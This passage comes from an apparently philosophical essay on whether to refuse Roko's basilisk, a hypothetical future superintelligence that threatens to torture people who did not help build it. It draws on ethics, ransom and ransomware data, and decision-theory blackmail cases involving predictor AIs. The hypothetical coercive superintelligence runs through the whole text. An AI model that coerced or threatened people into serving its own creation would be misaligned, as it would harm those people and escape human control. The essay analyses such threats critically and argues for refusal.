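The case for refusing the basilisk is stronger than Mill's case for refusing to worship, and somebody who thinks Mill should have said the word "good" can still accept it. Helping the basilisk hurts people, whereas a lie told to a tyrant to escape endless torture hurts nobody, and most of us would forgive such a lie or even recommend it. People who agree with Mill can also argue from his example that if he was right to refuse so little under such a threat, it must be right to refuse the basilisk, which wants money or years of work.

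The two threateners also differ in that Mill's already rules the world, whereas the basilisk has no power until people build it. Mill risked little by writing this, since he did not expect to meet such a being. The passage is good evidence of what he thought was right, but not of what he would have done if actually threatened with hell.

Mansel replied that a young son who cannot see why some of his experienced father's actions are good would be foolish to conclude that they are bad. He thought that God might differ from us as much as a father differs from a child. A defender of the benevolent basilisk could make the same argument about a superintelligence, which might understand morality far better than we do.

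This reply needs an independent reason to trust the stronger party. A son may have one, because his father has looked after him for years. The basilisk's target knows only that the agent is powerful and would torture people, which is not evidence that it is wise.

### Reasons that do not depend on results

Power does not give anyone a right to obedience. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates imagines hiding a dagger under his arm in a crowded market and boasting to Polus that he has a tyrant's power, since anyone he thinks should die will die at once. Polus agrees that this is not great power, because anyone with a knife or a torch could do as much. The basilisk could do far more harm than someone with a dagger, but that would not give it a better right to tell people what to do. So people don't owe obedience to a superior being, but it doesn't follow that they should refuse, because obeying someone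 who threatens them is often sensible.

The target of a threat can also object to being used. White's explanation of why threats are wrong begins with what he calls deliberative security. A person has it for an option if she can reasonably assume that other people will not do wrong because she chose it. Someone planning a trip should not have to consider whether another person will beat her up for going, and a threat forces her to consider it. White is unconvinced by the common view that a threat is wrong because it overrides the victim's will, since a person who hands a mugger her wallet because she wants to live is choosing rationally and fully endorses her wish to live.

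In another of White's examples, a friend warns that Ralph is likely to punch anyone who comments on the size of his nose. The listener can no longer comment safely, but the friend has done nothing wrong. If Ralph himself threatened to do this, he would be refusing to take responsibility for his own violence in order to control what other people say. On White's account, such a threat gives the target a reason for acting that ought not to exist. The threatener puts his own wishes above the target's reasons for acting otherwise and tries to subject the target to his will.

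This explains why people resent threats even when the demand is small, but it does not show that they should refuse. White notes that a person who refuses a mugger may be open to criticism for risking her own life and the welfare of her dependents. Giving a mugger twenty dollars is no disgrace, even though the mugger is using the victim as a source of cash. Being used is a much stronger reason to refuse when the purpose is terrible, and the basilisk would be using its helpers to build a torturer.

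Integrity works in a similar way. Williams's chemist George did not want to give up his opposition to chemical weapons just because other people's plans meant that keeping it would do harm. Someone who would drop any commitment under a large enough threat keeps their commitments only as long as nobody powerful objects. That is probably true of most of us to some degree, and often it doesn't matter, as with a taste in music, which nobody needs to suffer for. A commitment not to help torturers is different, because its main purpose is to restrain people when they are tempted or threatened.

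Kant illustrates self-respect by comparing a card player who loses and is annoyed at his own foolishness with one who wins by cheating and has to despise himself even though his purse is full. Similarly, a person who gained safety by helping the basilisk would have to live with knowing how they got it.

If self-respect were only a pleasant feeling, a threat of torture would easily outweigh it. Kant argues that the feeling can't be the basis of morality, because people feel remorse only if they already think they have done wrong. So the cheat's shame is a sign that he had a reason not to cheat, not the reason itself. The same applies to someone who cannot bear the thought of having helped the basilisk.

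Integrity and self-respect are therefore reasons to refuse only if one has already judged that complying would be wrong. In the malign version it would be, because helping would put other people in danger. In the benevolent version, if helping would be right without the threat, someone who refused just to avoid obeying would be acting from pride, and would not be a martyr if they suffered for it.

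### Whether refusing is a duty

Even if refusing is right, it might be more than anyone has to do. In *Can Virtue Ethics Account for Supererogation?*, Heyd (2015) credits J. O. Urmson's essay *Saints and Heroes* (1958) with single-handedly reviving the idea of supererogation, or going beyond duty, after centuries of neglect. Urmson objected that moral theories traditionally sort actions into duties, wrongs and morally indifferent acts, which he thought left no place for people who do far more than duty requires.

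Pybus, in a reply also called *Saints and Heroes*, explains how Urmson used the two words. A saint goes beyond duty where inclination or self-interest would stop most people, and a hero does so where fear would stop them. Someone who volunteers to nurse the sick in a city with plague is a saint, and someone who falls on a live grenade to save others is a hero. Urmson recognised that such people may feel morally bound to act as they do. Pybus denies that supererogatory acts exist and argues that the traditional categories can and should cover what saints and heroes do.

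A person who defies the basilisk may look like one of Urmson's heroes, since both face something terrifying. But Urmson's soldier would have done nothing wrong by staying where he was, whereas the basilisk's target would, by complying, help create a danger to others. An act is supererogatory, or beyond duty, only if a person may permissibly leave it undone, so refusing can't be supererogatory if complying is wrong. Anyone who thinks refusing is supererogatory therefore has to hold that complying is permissible, and has to answer the argument from complicity.

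One possible answer is that a duty can lapse when fulfilling it requires too great a sacrifice. If I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and a gunman is blocking the road, I don't have to go. But the duty not to harm others seems much harder to escape than the duty to keep a lunch appointment, or even to help people.

Kant makes a similar comparison. He says that people admire a man who dies rescuing others from a shipwreck mostly for doing more than he had to, but esteem him less because he also had a duty to himself. Their highest esteem goes to someone who gives up everything rather than break a duty that allows no exemption. On this view, the man who refuses to give false evidence is doing only what he must, although refusing takes at least as much courage as the rescue.

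Whether refusing the basilisk is a duty or supererogatory depends on what the person would have to do. Aquinas likewise thought that martyrdom was sometimes necessary for salvation and sometimes not. When helping would put others at serious risk, refusing is a duty, and anyone who helps has at best the kind of excuse that duress provides. If the help would be completely useless and the person knew it, complying might be permissible, and refusing could then be supererogatory. Giving up a career to campaign against the project could also be supererogatory, since it goes well beyond withholding help. On Pybus's view, these further acts must be either duties or not especially good, but refusing is still a duty in the ordinary case.

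### Refusals that change nothing

Socrates' refusal did not save Leon. The other four men arrested Leon without him, so a critic could say that Socrates risked his life for nothing.

Socrates could answer that he was trying to avoid being one of the people who took Leon to his death, not trying to rescue him. Parfit's example of two gunmen supports this answer, because both act wrongly although neither makes a difference. If Socrates had gone to Salamis, he would have been the fifth member of a group that together sent an innocent man to his death.

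Socrates also could not have known that his refusal would change nothing. Refusals often look futile only because other people did not join them. The other four men might have lost their nerve when he left, and if all five had gone home, the Thirty would have had to find someone else.

Socrates' refusal to fetch Leon may not have been completely futile, even as things turned out. Socrates says that the Thirty gave orders like this to many people because they wanted to implicate as many as possible in their crimes. They could no doubt have found other men to fetch Leon, but they failed to implicate Socrates.

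The futility objection is even weaker against someone who refuses the basilisk. The Thirty could already reach Leon, but the basilisk can't harm anyone unless people build it. A refusal that makes the agent slightly less likely to exist does some good, even if nobody ever finds out.

### Whether refusing is self-indulgent

Another criticism is that people who refuse on principle care too much about their own moral purity. If Williams's Jim refused to shoot mainly to stay pure, he would be treating nineteen lives as less important than his self-image.

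The objection has some force in his case, but little against refusing the malign basilisk, because refusing also protects other people. In that situation, the person who complies is putting themselves first. The refuser's motive also matters. Somebody who says "I won't help because it would torture people" is thinking about the victims, but "I am not the sort of person who gives in" may come from somebody thinking mostly about themselves.

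Kant admired refusals, but he was suspicious of the second attitude. He thought that a flattering idea of one's own merit mixes self-love into the motive, and that teaching children to imitate noble and magnanimous deeds makes them dreamers who neglect ordinary duties. His warning is useful here because people reading about the basilisk can easily picture themselves as lone resisters of a future tyrant without risking anything. Most people who decline to help it are not being heroic and don't need to be.

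### People who depend on the refuser

Kant describes an honest man whose family will fall into poverty unless he slanders an innocent person. Some of us will wonder whether he is entitled to refuse when his family will suffer for it. A parent who goes to prison on principle leaves behind children who had no say in the decision.

This matters a great deal, and it can be reason enough to comply when the demand is fairly innocent. A father of three should probably give a mugger his wallet. But people usually think duties to family have limits. A man may spend his savings on his daughter's operation even if the money could help strangers more, but he may not steal another child's medicine for her.

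In the basilisk case, this objection mostly supports refusing. The punishment would come decades later, perhaps to a copy, so it would not deprive the target's children of a parent while they were growing up. Complying would hurt them immediately if the agent wanted all the family's disposable income. In the malign version, the agent might also kill the children.

### "No one has that much courage"

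The April 2026 LessWrong post defending compliance accepted that refusing might be "the truly morally right thing to do", but added that "no one has that much courage". If that were literally true, telling people to refuse would be pointless.

People have refused under threat of painful death, and some have held out under torture. A defender of the post could reply that a superintelligence could do worse than any human torturer, and that everyone would eventually give in. That is probably right, since anyone would say or do almost anything to stop centuries of agony.

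But nobody has to hold out under the basilisk's torture in order to refuse it. An ordinary torturer offers to stop if the victim gives in, so the victim has to keep refusing through the pain. The basilisk can't torture anyone until it exists, and by then it no longer needs help to come into existence. Its victims could beg and repent, but they could not go back and make the donation. The refusal is already complete before the pain begins. (Once it existed, the agent could demand something else, but that would be a new threat, and an ordinary one.)

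The target needs the courage to live with a fear of something that will probably never happen. That can be very hard for an anxious person, but this kind of courage is common. People who carry a gene for a terrible disease live with a similar fear, and what they fear is often much more likely to happen.

The remark also treats a prediction as a reason. A person who thinks "nobody could refuse this, so I will help" has decided to comply without discovering whether they could have refused. In Kant's false witness example, the man facing the gallows can still refuse until he speaks in court. He doesn't know whether he will be brave enough, and he can't find out by calculating how brave people usually are.

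Some people will still give in, and those overwhelmed by terror may have an excuse. It would be a mistake to demand that the others be certain they will hold out. They can decide to refuse while admitting that they may weaken later, and the project goes without their help for as long as they refuse.

### When other people would bear the punishment

A martyr accepts their own suffering. If the basilisk would torture the target's sister instead, the target cannot accept it on her behalf, and it would be grotesque to praise them for being willing to let her suffer. Polus's would-be tyrant has to watch torturers hurt his wife and children, but in his reply Socrates considers only how wretched the man himself is. Socrates would rather suffer wrong than do it, but that preference doesn't settle whether to do wrong or let someone else suffer it.

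White shows the difference by changing whom the mugger threatens to shoot. If the mugger will shoot a bystander unless you hand over your money, your decision about the money is also a decision about the bystander's life. The mugger is mainly to blame if he fires, but others could fairly accuse you of callousness for keeping your money. Even when refusing is right, you may have to answer for deciding to let the threatener carry out the threat. The mugger wrongs the bystander by endangering them, and he wrongs you by making you responsible for protecting them from him.

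It follows that self-respect and integrity are poor reasons for refusing when others would pay. A man who let his sister die rather than hand over an heirloom could not defend himself by saying that he never gives in to bullies. If the demand itself is harmless, he should normally meet it. (Whether a general policy of refusing would prevent enough later threats to change this is a separate question.)

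The defence of refusing must rest on the harm that complying would do to other people. If the target's help would endanger many more strangers than there are hostages, the target can refuse for the strangers' sake, and can tell the hostages so without embarrassment. Refusing is much harder to justify if the hostages outnumber the strangers. Someone who thinks helping a torturer is always worse than letting one act might still refuse, but few people would accept that view no matter how many hostages there were.

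Kant's story of the honest man seems clear partly because the man's family faces only poverty, while the slander he refuses to join could cost an innocent woman her life. If the prince had threatened to execute the man's children, a young listener might feel horror as well as admiration.

Consent can also help justify a refusal that puts others at risk. If a woman tells her husband not to betray his friends for her sake, the risk is partly her own choice, and he can refuse without imposing his principles on her. Young children cannot give such permission, and neither can strangers who have never heard of the threat.

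The distinction matters even in the simplest version of the basilisk if a copy would not be the same person as the target. The target would then be choosing for someone else, so refusing could not strictly be martyrdom. But unlike an ordinary hostage, the copy would share the target's values and remember deciding to refuse, so it would probably agree with the decision, at least at first. Under torture it would very likely change its mind, as the original would.

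## Whether refusing to pay deters later threats

When a family pays a ransom, the kidnappers get money for their next operation and learn that kidnapping works, both of which put other people in danger. The argument for refusing is that kidnappers would eventually give up if nobody paid them, so each refusal protects future hostages, even if it ends badly for the current one.

Paying a ransom can cause harm in two separate ways. The kidnappers can use the money to buy weapons, even if the payment tempts nobody to take another hostage. News of the payment can also tempt imitators, even if the police recover the money the same evening.

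### A hostage's claim to rescue

The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) argues that paying ransoms probably loses more lives than it saves because the money arms more fighters. It reports that militant groups had collected about $125 million in ransoms over six years.

Howard (2017), in *Kidnapped*, also objects to paying ransoms more because of what the money funds than because it encourages later kidnappings. He argues that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder obliges it to pay terrorists' ransoms unless it has a stronger reason not to. He considers the objection that paying endangers other citizens abroad by making kidnappings more likely, but decides that it isn't strong enough. He accepts the objection that a state that pays becomes complicit in the group's later injustices by helping to fund them. He concludes that paying is wrong unless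 the state can offset its contribution, for example by spending enough to protect the group's other victims.

A government owes protection both to a kidnapped child and to strangers who might be kidnapped next year, but parents owe more to their own child than to those strangers. The philosopher Moen discusses a Danish couple and their three children, whom Somali pirates had captured at sea. He grants that refusing to pay does people great harm but thinks that paying does more, because it encourages piracy.

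Brian Jenkins, who began studying hostage negotiations in 1972, treats governments and families differently. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018), written for the research organisation RAND, he opposes ransom payments by the US government. He has also worked on private cases that ended in payment, and sees no contradiction in this. American policy makes a similar distinction, and President Obama confirmed in 2015 that the government would not prosecute families who paid. The compromise is humane, but it weakens deterrence because a kidnapper who wants money will take it from a family as readily as from the government.

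### Evidence from kidnappings

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested the argument on kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, which say they make no concessions; the European Union without Britain; and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy. They modeled the number of kidnappings as varying randomly around an underlying rate and estimated when that rate changed. They estimated that kidnappers' success in winning concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. For the whole period, the estimate was 26% to 57%.

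Sandler said more bluntly in Horner's *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (2016) that a government that gives in gets one hostage back and loses roughly one more, so it is "trading one for one". If governments always paid and the trade really were one for one, the kidnappings would never end. The number of people in captivity at any given time would not rise, but the kidnappers would collect a new ransom in every round, which is a reason to share Howard's concern about the money.

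By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank collected public reports on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 to 2016. They included 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. France has often paid ransoms and Britain refuses to, yet kidnappers took almost equal numbers of people from the two countries, which have similar populations.

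It did find a link between a government's refusal to pay and what happened to hostages after their capture. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages. It murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity.

Hatred of the United States probably explains part of this gap. But a West Point study that Jenkins discusses noted that jihadists viewed France similarly and still released French hostages much more often. Anyone who refuses to pay should therefore not expect the kidnappers to give up and release the hostage.

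Jenkins found little evidence that the American policy deters anyone. The policy dates from 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September held two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of prisoners including Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in. The gunmen heard the news and killed both diplomats and a Belgian official within hours. Nixon's answer about that case became the general policy. Kidnappers took 356 Americans between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year, and Jenkins saw no noticeable fall that he could credit to the policy.

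Jenkins has better evidence that paying encourages kidnappers. In Brazil, guerrillas exchanged the American ambassador for 15 prisoners in 1969, the German ambassador for 40 in 1970 and later the Swiss ambassador for 70. Argentina's government refused to make concessions, so guerrillas there turned to companies, whose ransoms rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. But refusing did not stop kidnappings in Uruguay, where many of the kidnappers wanted publicity. Kidnappings had declined in all three countries by the mid-1970s, and he thinks this was mainly because the governments crushed the groups responsible, often brutally.

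### Why the studies disagree

The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. New America compared how many people kidnappers took from each country, while Brandt and colleagues estimated how many more they took because of earlier concessions. Americans could be the most frequent victims and still be kidnapped less often than if their government had paid. Sandler believes this is the case, because terrorists want American hostages for propaganda whatever the US government does.

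Neither comparison isolates the effect of paying. Nobody knows how many French or British citizens were within reach of kidnappers, so similar totals could hide very different risks. The estimate by Brandt and colleagues could partly reflect kidnappers' skill, since a group that is good at kidnapping will tend both to win concessions and to take more hostages, even if the concessions didn't cause the later kidnappings. Jenkins mentions al-Qaeda's kidnappers in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. They may have taken more Europeans for that reason, rather than because European governments paid.

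The records are also poor. Colombia's data include more than 30 times as many people kidnapped by the FARC guerrillas as a leading global database does, according to The Monkey Cage's *The U.S. believes that kidnapped journalist Austin Tice is still alive* (2018). Governments that pay have a reason to keep quiet, and so do families in some countries, which have frozen the bank accounts of those who report a kidnapping.

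A country's official policy is therefore a bad guide to what kidnappers received. Between 1978 and 2000, somebody made concessions in 23.1% of the cases involving Americans, despite the American policy against concessions, partly because other governments gave in and partly because the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. From 2001 to 2013 the figure was 10.7% for Americans, against 23.8% for citizens of the ten countries that reportedly paid. So the studies compare a concession rate of about one in ten with a rate of about one in four, and none of them includes a group of hostages for whom everybody refused.

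Refusing to pay can deter only people who want payment. A group that wants publicity, or an excuse to kill Americans on camera, gets what it wants from a refusal. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an essay that argues for paying, notes that ISIS held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before it demanded any ransom.

On this evidence, paying probably encourages kidnappers who want money. It is much less clear that one country's refusal protects its citizens while other countries, companies and families keep paying.

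### Ransomware

Ransomware is a better test, because there are thousands of attacks a year and most of the attackers want money. The software locks or steals a victim's data, and criminals then demand payment to restore the data or keep it private.

Many more ransomware victims now refuse to pay. The analysis company Chainalysis estimates that 78.9% of victims paid in 2022, 62.8% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, reported another record low payment rate among its clients in the second quarter of 2026. A Coveware employee told the Japanese site ASCII.jp that the rate was 19%. The rate was 15% for attacks that only stole data, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

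Not every source shows a fall in the share of victims who pay. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* reports that 24% of ransomware victims paid in the cases the consultancy S-RM handled in 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. S-RM's 2025 caseload covered more than 800 incidents of all kinds. Chainalysis's figure for 2024 is 62.8%, so the rate depends heavily on whose cases are counted.

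Ransomware attacks appear to have risen even as fewer victims pay, whereas one might expect them to fall if refusing deterred attackers. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. This count is an imperfect measure of attacks, because gangs use the sites to pressure victims, and one who pays quickly may never appear there. More refusals could therefore lengthen the list even if the number of attacks stayed the same. But Chainalysis also found that attacks rose by 50% in 2025, an increase too large to dismiss easily.

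Attackers can earn more even when a smaller share of victims pay, if the payments are large enough. Coveware's clients paid in 23% of cases in the third quarter of 2025, and the average payment was $376,941, according to TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?*. That comes to about $87,000 per attack. In the second quarter of 2026, only 19% paid, but the average payment had risen to $1,880,612, or about $357,000 per attack, roughly four times as much. The average rose mainly because a few victims, including law firms with sensitive files, paid very large sums.

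Chainalysis's broader figures look more encouraging. Total payments fell in 2025, to about $820 million, while attacks rose by half, so the average attack earned at least a third less. Attacks may have risen anyway because they took less work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) quotes a researcher who says that many gangs now steal data without encrypting it, which is quicker and lets one group hit many victims at once. Attacks might have risen even more if victims had kept paying as they did in 2022, but nobody can observe that.

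Refusing can hurt the victim. In 2026, the state of Berlin refused to pay attackers about $2.3 million, and they published 5.7 terabytes of stolen data, including residents' personal information. But paying often turns out badly too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) describes a South African company, MIP Holdings, that paid a gang to delete its data. The gang later began to extort the company's clients. A Coveware employee knew of a victim who had paid eight times.

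On 3 December 2026, the British government announced plans to ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. Private companies outside these sectors could still pay, but medium and large ones would have to report attacks within 72 hours, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*. The government intends to put the ban in a National Security Bill but has given no timetable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*.

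In an earlier consultation, 72% of respondents supported the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covered. But Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports that specialists at a 2025 workshop pointed out that most attackers choose victims opportunistically and that Britain probably accounts for less than a tenth of victims worldwide. A gang that attacks whoever has left a password exposed may not check whether the victim can legally pay. If it does check, it may move on to private companies, as Argentina's guerrillas did.

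### When a lone refuser becomes an example

Whoever refuses bears the whole punishment, while any deterrence benefits everyone. Refusing alone may also deter nobody and only make the punishment worse.

A reputation for always refusing seems to make a person a poor target for extortion, but it can backfire when someone makes the same threat to a whole group. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who writes on LessWrong, illustrates this in *Blackmail, continued* with plea bargaining in the United States, where prosecutors are often said to pile up charges so that defendants will plead guilty to a lesser one and avoid a trial. (Whether this counts as extortion depends on whether the prosecutors have a right to seek the sentences they threaten.) To keep the threat credible, prosecutors occasionally have to put someone who declines the deal on trial and ask for a ridiculous sentence. A defendant who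 announces that they will never make a deal becomes an obvious choice for such a trial.

It doesn't help much if the prosecutor knows that this defendant will never give in, because other defendants might see a stubborn person go free and start pretending to be stubborn. One commenter on the post says the refuser would be safe only if the prosecutor could recognise genuine refusers and everyone else knew it. Another suggests that prosecutors may simply follow a routine, in which case they wouldn't notice the defendant's stubbornness at all.

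Whether a target should refuse can depend on what other targets do. Suppose a gang demands protection money from two shopkeepers, Ann and Ben. Paying costs the payer 4 units. Each payment also strengthens the gang, which leads to later demands that cost each shopkeeper 3 units. If the gang wrecks a shop, its owner loses 8 units. The table shows Ann's total loss.

| What the gang does | Both refuse | Ann refuses, Ben pays | Ann pays, Ben refuses | Both pay |
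|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecks the shop of anyone who refuses | 8 | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Gives up if both refuse, otherwise wrecks the refuser's shop | 0 | 11 | 7 | 10 |

If the gang wrecks every refuser's shop, Ann loses less by paying, whether or not Ben pays. She loses 7 instead of 8 if he refuses, and 10 instead of 11 if he pays. Ben reasons the same way, so they both pay and lose 10 each, although they would have lost only 8 each if both had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to refuse won't help unless something enforces the promise, because each would still lose less by paying.

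If the gang would give up when both Ann and Ben refused, Ann has no reason to pay as long as Ben is likely enough to refuse. With these numbers, a chance of more than one in eight is enough.

More generally, let *a* be the price of paying, *e* the later harm that each payment does to each target, *n* the number of targets and *H* the punishment. When the threatener punishes every refuser, the targets face a prisoner's dilemma if

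a + e < H < a + ne.

The left side is what a person loses by paying, and the right side is what each person loses if everyone pays. With thousands of targets, *e* can be too small for any of them to notice while *ne* is large. Ransomware victims are probably often in this position. This supports a legal ban on paying, because a hospital that faces a fine has less to gain by paying when others refuse. If *H* is greater than *a + ne*, the targets are better off if they all pay, and the case for refusing has to rest on harm to people outside the group.

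Plea bargaining may be closer to an assurance problem. Another commenter cites estimates that plea bargains settle more than 90% of cases, and points out that if every defendant demanded a trial, the courts could not cope and prosecutors would have to drop most cases. A defendant who was sure the others would hold out might then prefer to hold out too, but one who holds out alone gets the extreme sentence that prosecutors threatened.

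When only some targets refuse to pay, those who refuse can end up worse off than if everyone refused or everyone paid. *Closing the Gap*, a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that the international ban on paying terrorists has had this effect. Some governments ignore the ban, so kidnappers expect and demand larger ransoms, and hostages from countries that obey it are treated worse.

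Refusing can, however, be a way of free-riding on people who pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a threatener who extorts many people at once and might not carry out the threat if enough of them pay. A person might then refuse in the hope that the others will pay and keep everyone safe. This works only if the payments themselves do little harm.

### A single threat from an agent that does not exist yet

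The basilisk's targets face an assurance problem, like Ann and Ben's second case, because if they all refuse to help build it, it never exists and can't punish anyone. The April 2026 LessWrong post that defended complying with the basilisk wrongly called the choice a prisoner's dilemma.

A severe punishment makes assurance much harder to get. If a wrecked shop cost Ann 700 units instead of 8, she would need to be more than 99% sure that Ben would refuse too before refusing was in her interest, and at 7 million units, more than 99.9999% sure. Someone who fears the basilisk for their own sake will find it hard to be that confident that strangers will refuse. These figures are based on the assumption that paying brings safety, though, and they leave out the harm to everyone else.

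Howard's objection about funding injustice applies to the basilisk even though the basilisk would make its threat only once. The objection is stronger in this case because the basilisk depends entirely on its helpers, while a terrorist group that receives no ransom can still rob a bank.

The argument that paying encourages later threats applies much less to the basilisk, because it depends on repetition. Kidnappers who make money from one hostage can take another next month, but the basilisk needs people to build it only once. If it won't threaten anyone else afterward, refusing it can't protect later targets.

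Other people could still learn from what happens. If an AI project raised a lot of money from donors who feared its future product, a rival project would have a reason to make its own product sound as vindictive. Public refusals could discourage builders who hear about them, because if such stories raised no money, nobody would have a financial motive to tell them or to build a machine that matched them. Builders are also subject to the law, which matters if Jenkins is right that arresting kidnappers and breaking up their gangs does more than any policy on ransoms.

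Making an example of someone also requires an audience whose behavior the punishment could change. A prosecutor might prosecute one defendant to deter others, but once the basilisk exists, it no longer needs to frighten people into creating it. It might want a reputation for ruthlessness so that it could make other demands later. But torturing people for failing to donate decades earlier seems a poor way to build that reputation, especially if it could instead punish someone who was refusing its current demands.

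New America's finding that ransom policy has little effect on who gets kidnapped is weak evidence about the basilisk. Kidnappers often take whoever is nearby, without knowing their nationality, let alone their government's policy. The agent in Roko's story picks out exactly the people who knew about it and didn't help build it. An agent that well informed wouldn't overlook a refusal, as a kidnapper might, but the refuser also couldn't hope to escape its notice.

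Ransomware gangs can base their demands on what earlier victims paid. The basilisk will have no earlier victims, so people's willingness to refuse can affect its threat only if it can work out how they would respond without having seen them respond.

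## Refusing an agent that can predict you

A threatener who can predict people can work out who would give in before she threatens anyone, and leave everyone else alone. She doesn't need to learn from earlier victims, so being the sort of person who refuses might protect even someone who has never refused a threat and will face only one in their life.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a case called mechanical blackmail. A threatener has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once started, the program automatically sends the target a letter, and only a $1,000 payment from him within 24 hours can stop it. She wants the money but does not want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that he would pay, and her predictions are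 always right.

Suppose the letter arrives. A target who follows causal decision theory reasons that the program is already running and that he can't change that. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so he pays. The threatener started the program because she foresaw that he would pay.

A target who follows functional decision theory compares the two answers his decision procedure could give to such a letter. If the answer is to pay, the threatener will have predicted this and sent the letter, so he loses $1,000. If the answer is to refuse, she will have predicted that and sent no letter. He loses nothing in that case, so he would refuse.

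To predict his response, the threatener has to work out what he would do if her letter came. She never sends it because she predicts that he would refuse, so he has reason to consider a letter that will never come. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, say that an agent that reasons this way acts as if it could not tell whether it is really seeing the threat or is only part of the threatener's prediction.

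### When it is too late to precommit

A follower of causal decision theory can partly protect himself against predictors. Before the threatener makes her prediction, he would pay to bind himself to refusing, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $2,000,000 if he ever gives her money. He would consider the contract worth having because it would cause her to predict a refusal.

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case, retro blackmail, in which this remedy comes too late. A researcher who is good at predicting AI systems has a computer virus. If he deploys it, he and a wealthy AI system will each lose $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. He will deploy the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay, and he bases his prediction on a copy of the system's original code that he already has. Before he decides, the system gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it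 would always refuse.

If the system follows causal decision theory, it turns down the chance to commit itself to refusing. The researcher's decision depends on what he learns from the old code, which the system can no longer affect. If that code shows that the system would make the commitment, he will leave it alone anyway. If the code shows that it wouldn't, he will deploy the virus, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. So the commitment could only do harm. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the system might pay $49 million to avoid having to make it. The researcher can work this out from the code, so he deploys the virus.

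A system that follows functional decision theory would notice that the researcher is studying a copy of the procedure it is now using. The copy will reach the same conclusion about committing as the system does, and the researcher will see that conclusion. The system therefore commits to refusing, and the researcher leaves it alone because he can predict the refusal.

The example shows that it isn't enough to choose a policy (a rule for responding to each possible observation) instead of choosing each act as it comes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal reasoner that chose policies would refuse in an ordinary case, where the choice of policy comes before the prediction. In the retro case, it would still pay, because it would treat the copy's behaviour as independent of its own.

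A person would be in a similar position if a threatener predicted them from records that were older than their decision to refuse. Resolving today never to give in does not change old emails. It helps only if the emails already show someone who would come to make that resolution. (Whether anyone alive now could stand in this relation to a future superintelligence is a separate problem.)

### How accurate the threatener must be

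No real predictor is perfect. Suppose the threatener in the mechanical case always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. Always paying costs the target $1,000, while always refusing costs $1,000,000 × e on average, because the threatener sometimes starts the program by mistake and the target lets it run. Refusing is the better policy only if e is below 0.1%.

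Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. At that rate, a follower of functional decision theory would refuse even after receiving the letter, knowing that the threatener had made a mistake. They say the target should pay if the error rate is 0.011%. This seems to be a misprint for 0.11%, since at 0.011% a refuser would lose only $110 on average.

More generally, refusing is the better policy if e is less than the loss from complying divided by the threatened harm. That ratio is also Ellsberg's critical risk, but here it is compared with the chance that a refuser receives a threat at all.

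| Demand | Threatened harm | Refusing is better if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $150 million | 67% |
| $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% |
| $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | $1 billion | 0.0001% |

The top row has the sums from retro blackmail, where refusing would be worthwhile even against a mediocre predictor. Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time about both payers and refusers. With those sums, a refuser loses $15 million on average and a payer loses $90 million. In the mechanical case, with the same predictor, a refuser loses $100,000 on average and a payer loses $900.

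The worse the threat, the more accurate the predictor must be before refusing is in the target's interest. If the threat is centuries of torture, the necessary accuracy may be beyond any predictor. Functional decision theory therefore doesn't always favor refusing. Someone who followed it faithfully could decide to comply if they thought the basilisk might mispredict their choice.

A threatener could exploit this by threatening something worse. If her error rate is 0.05%, a threat of $1 million makes refusing cost $500 on average, so the target refuses. A threat of $3 million raises the average cost to $1,500, so the target pays. In the mechanical case, she has a reason to hold back because she suffers the same harm. If her targets include as many refusers as payers, she gains $1,000 from each payer but loses an average of $1,500 on each refuser. An agent that could torture people with little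 harm to itself would have much less reason to hold back.

### With the letter in hand

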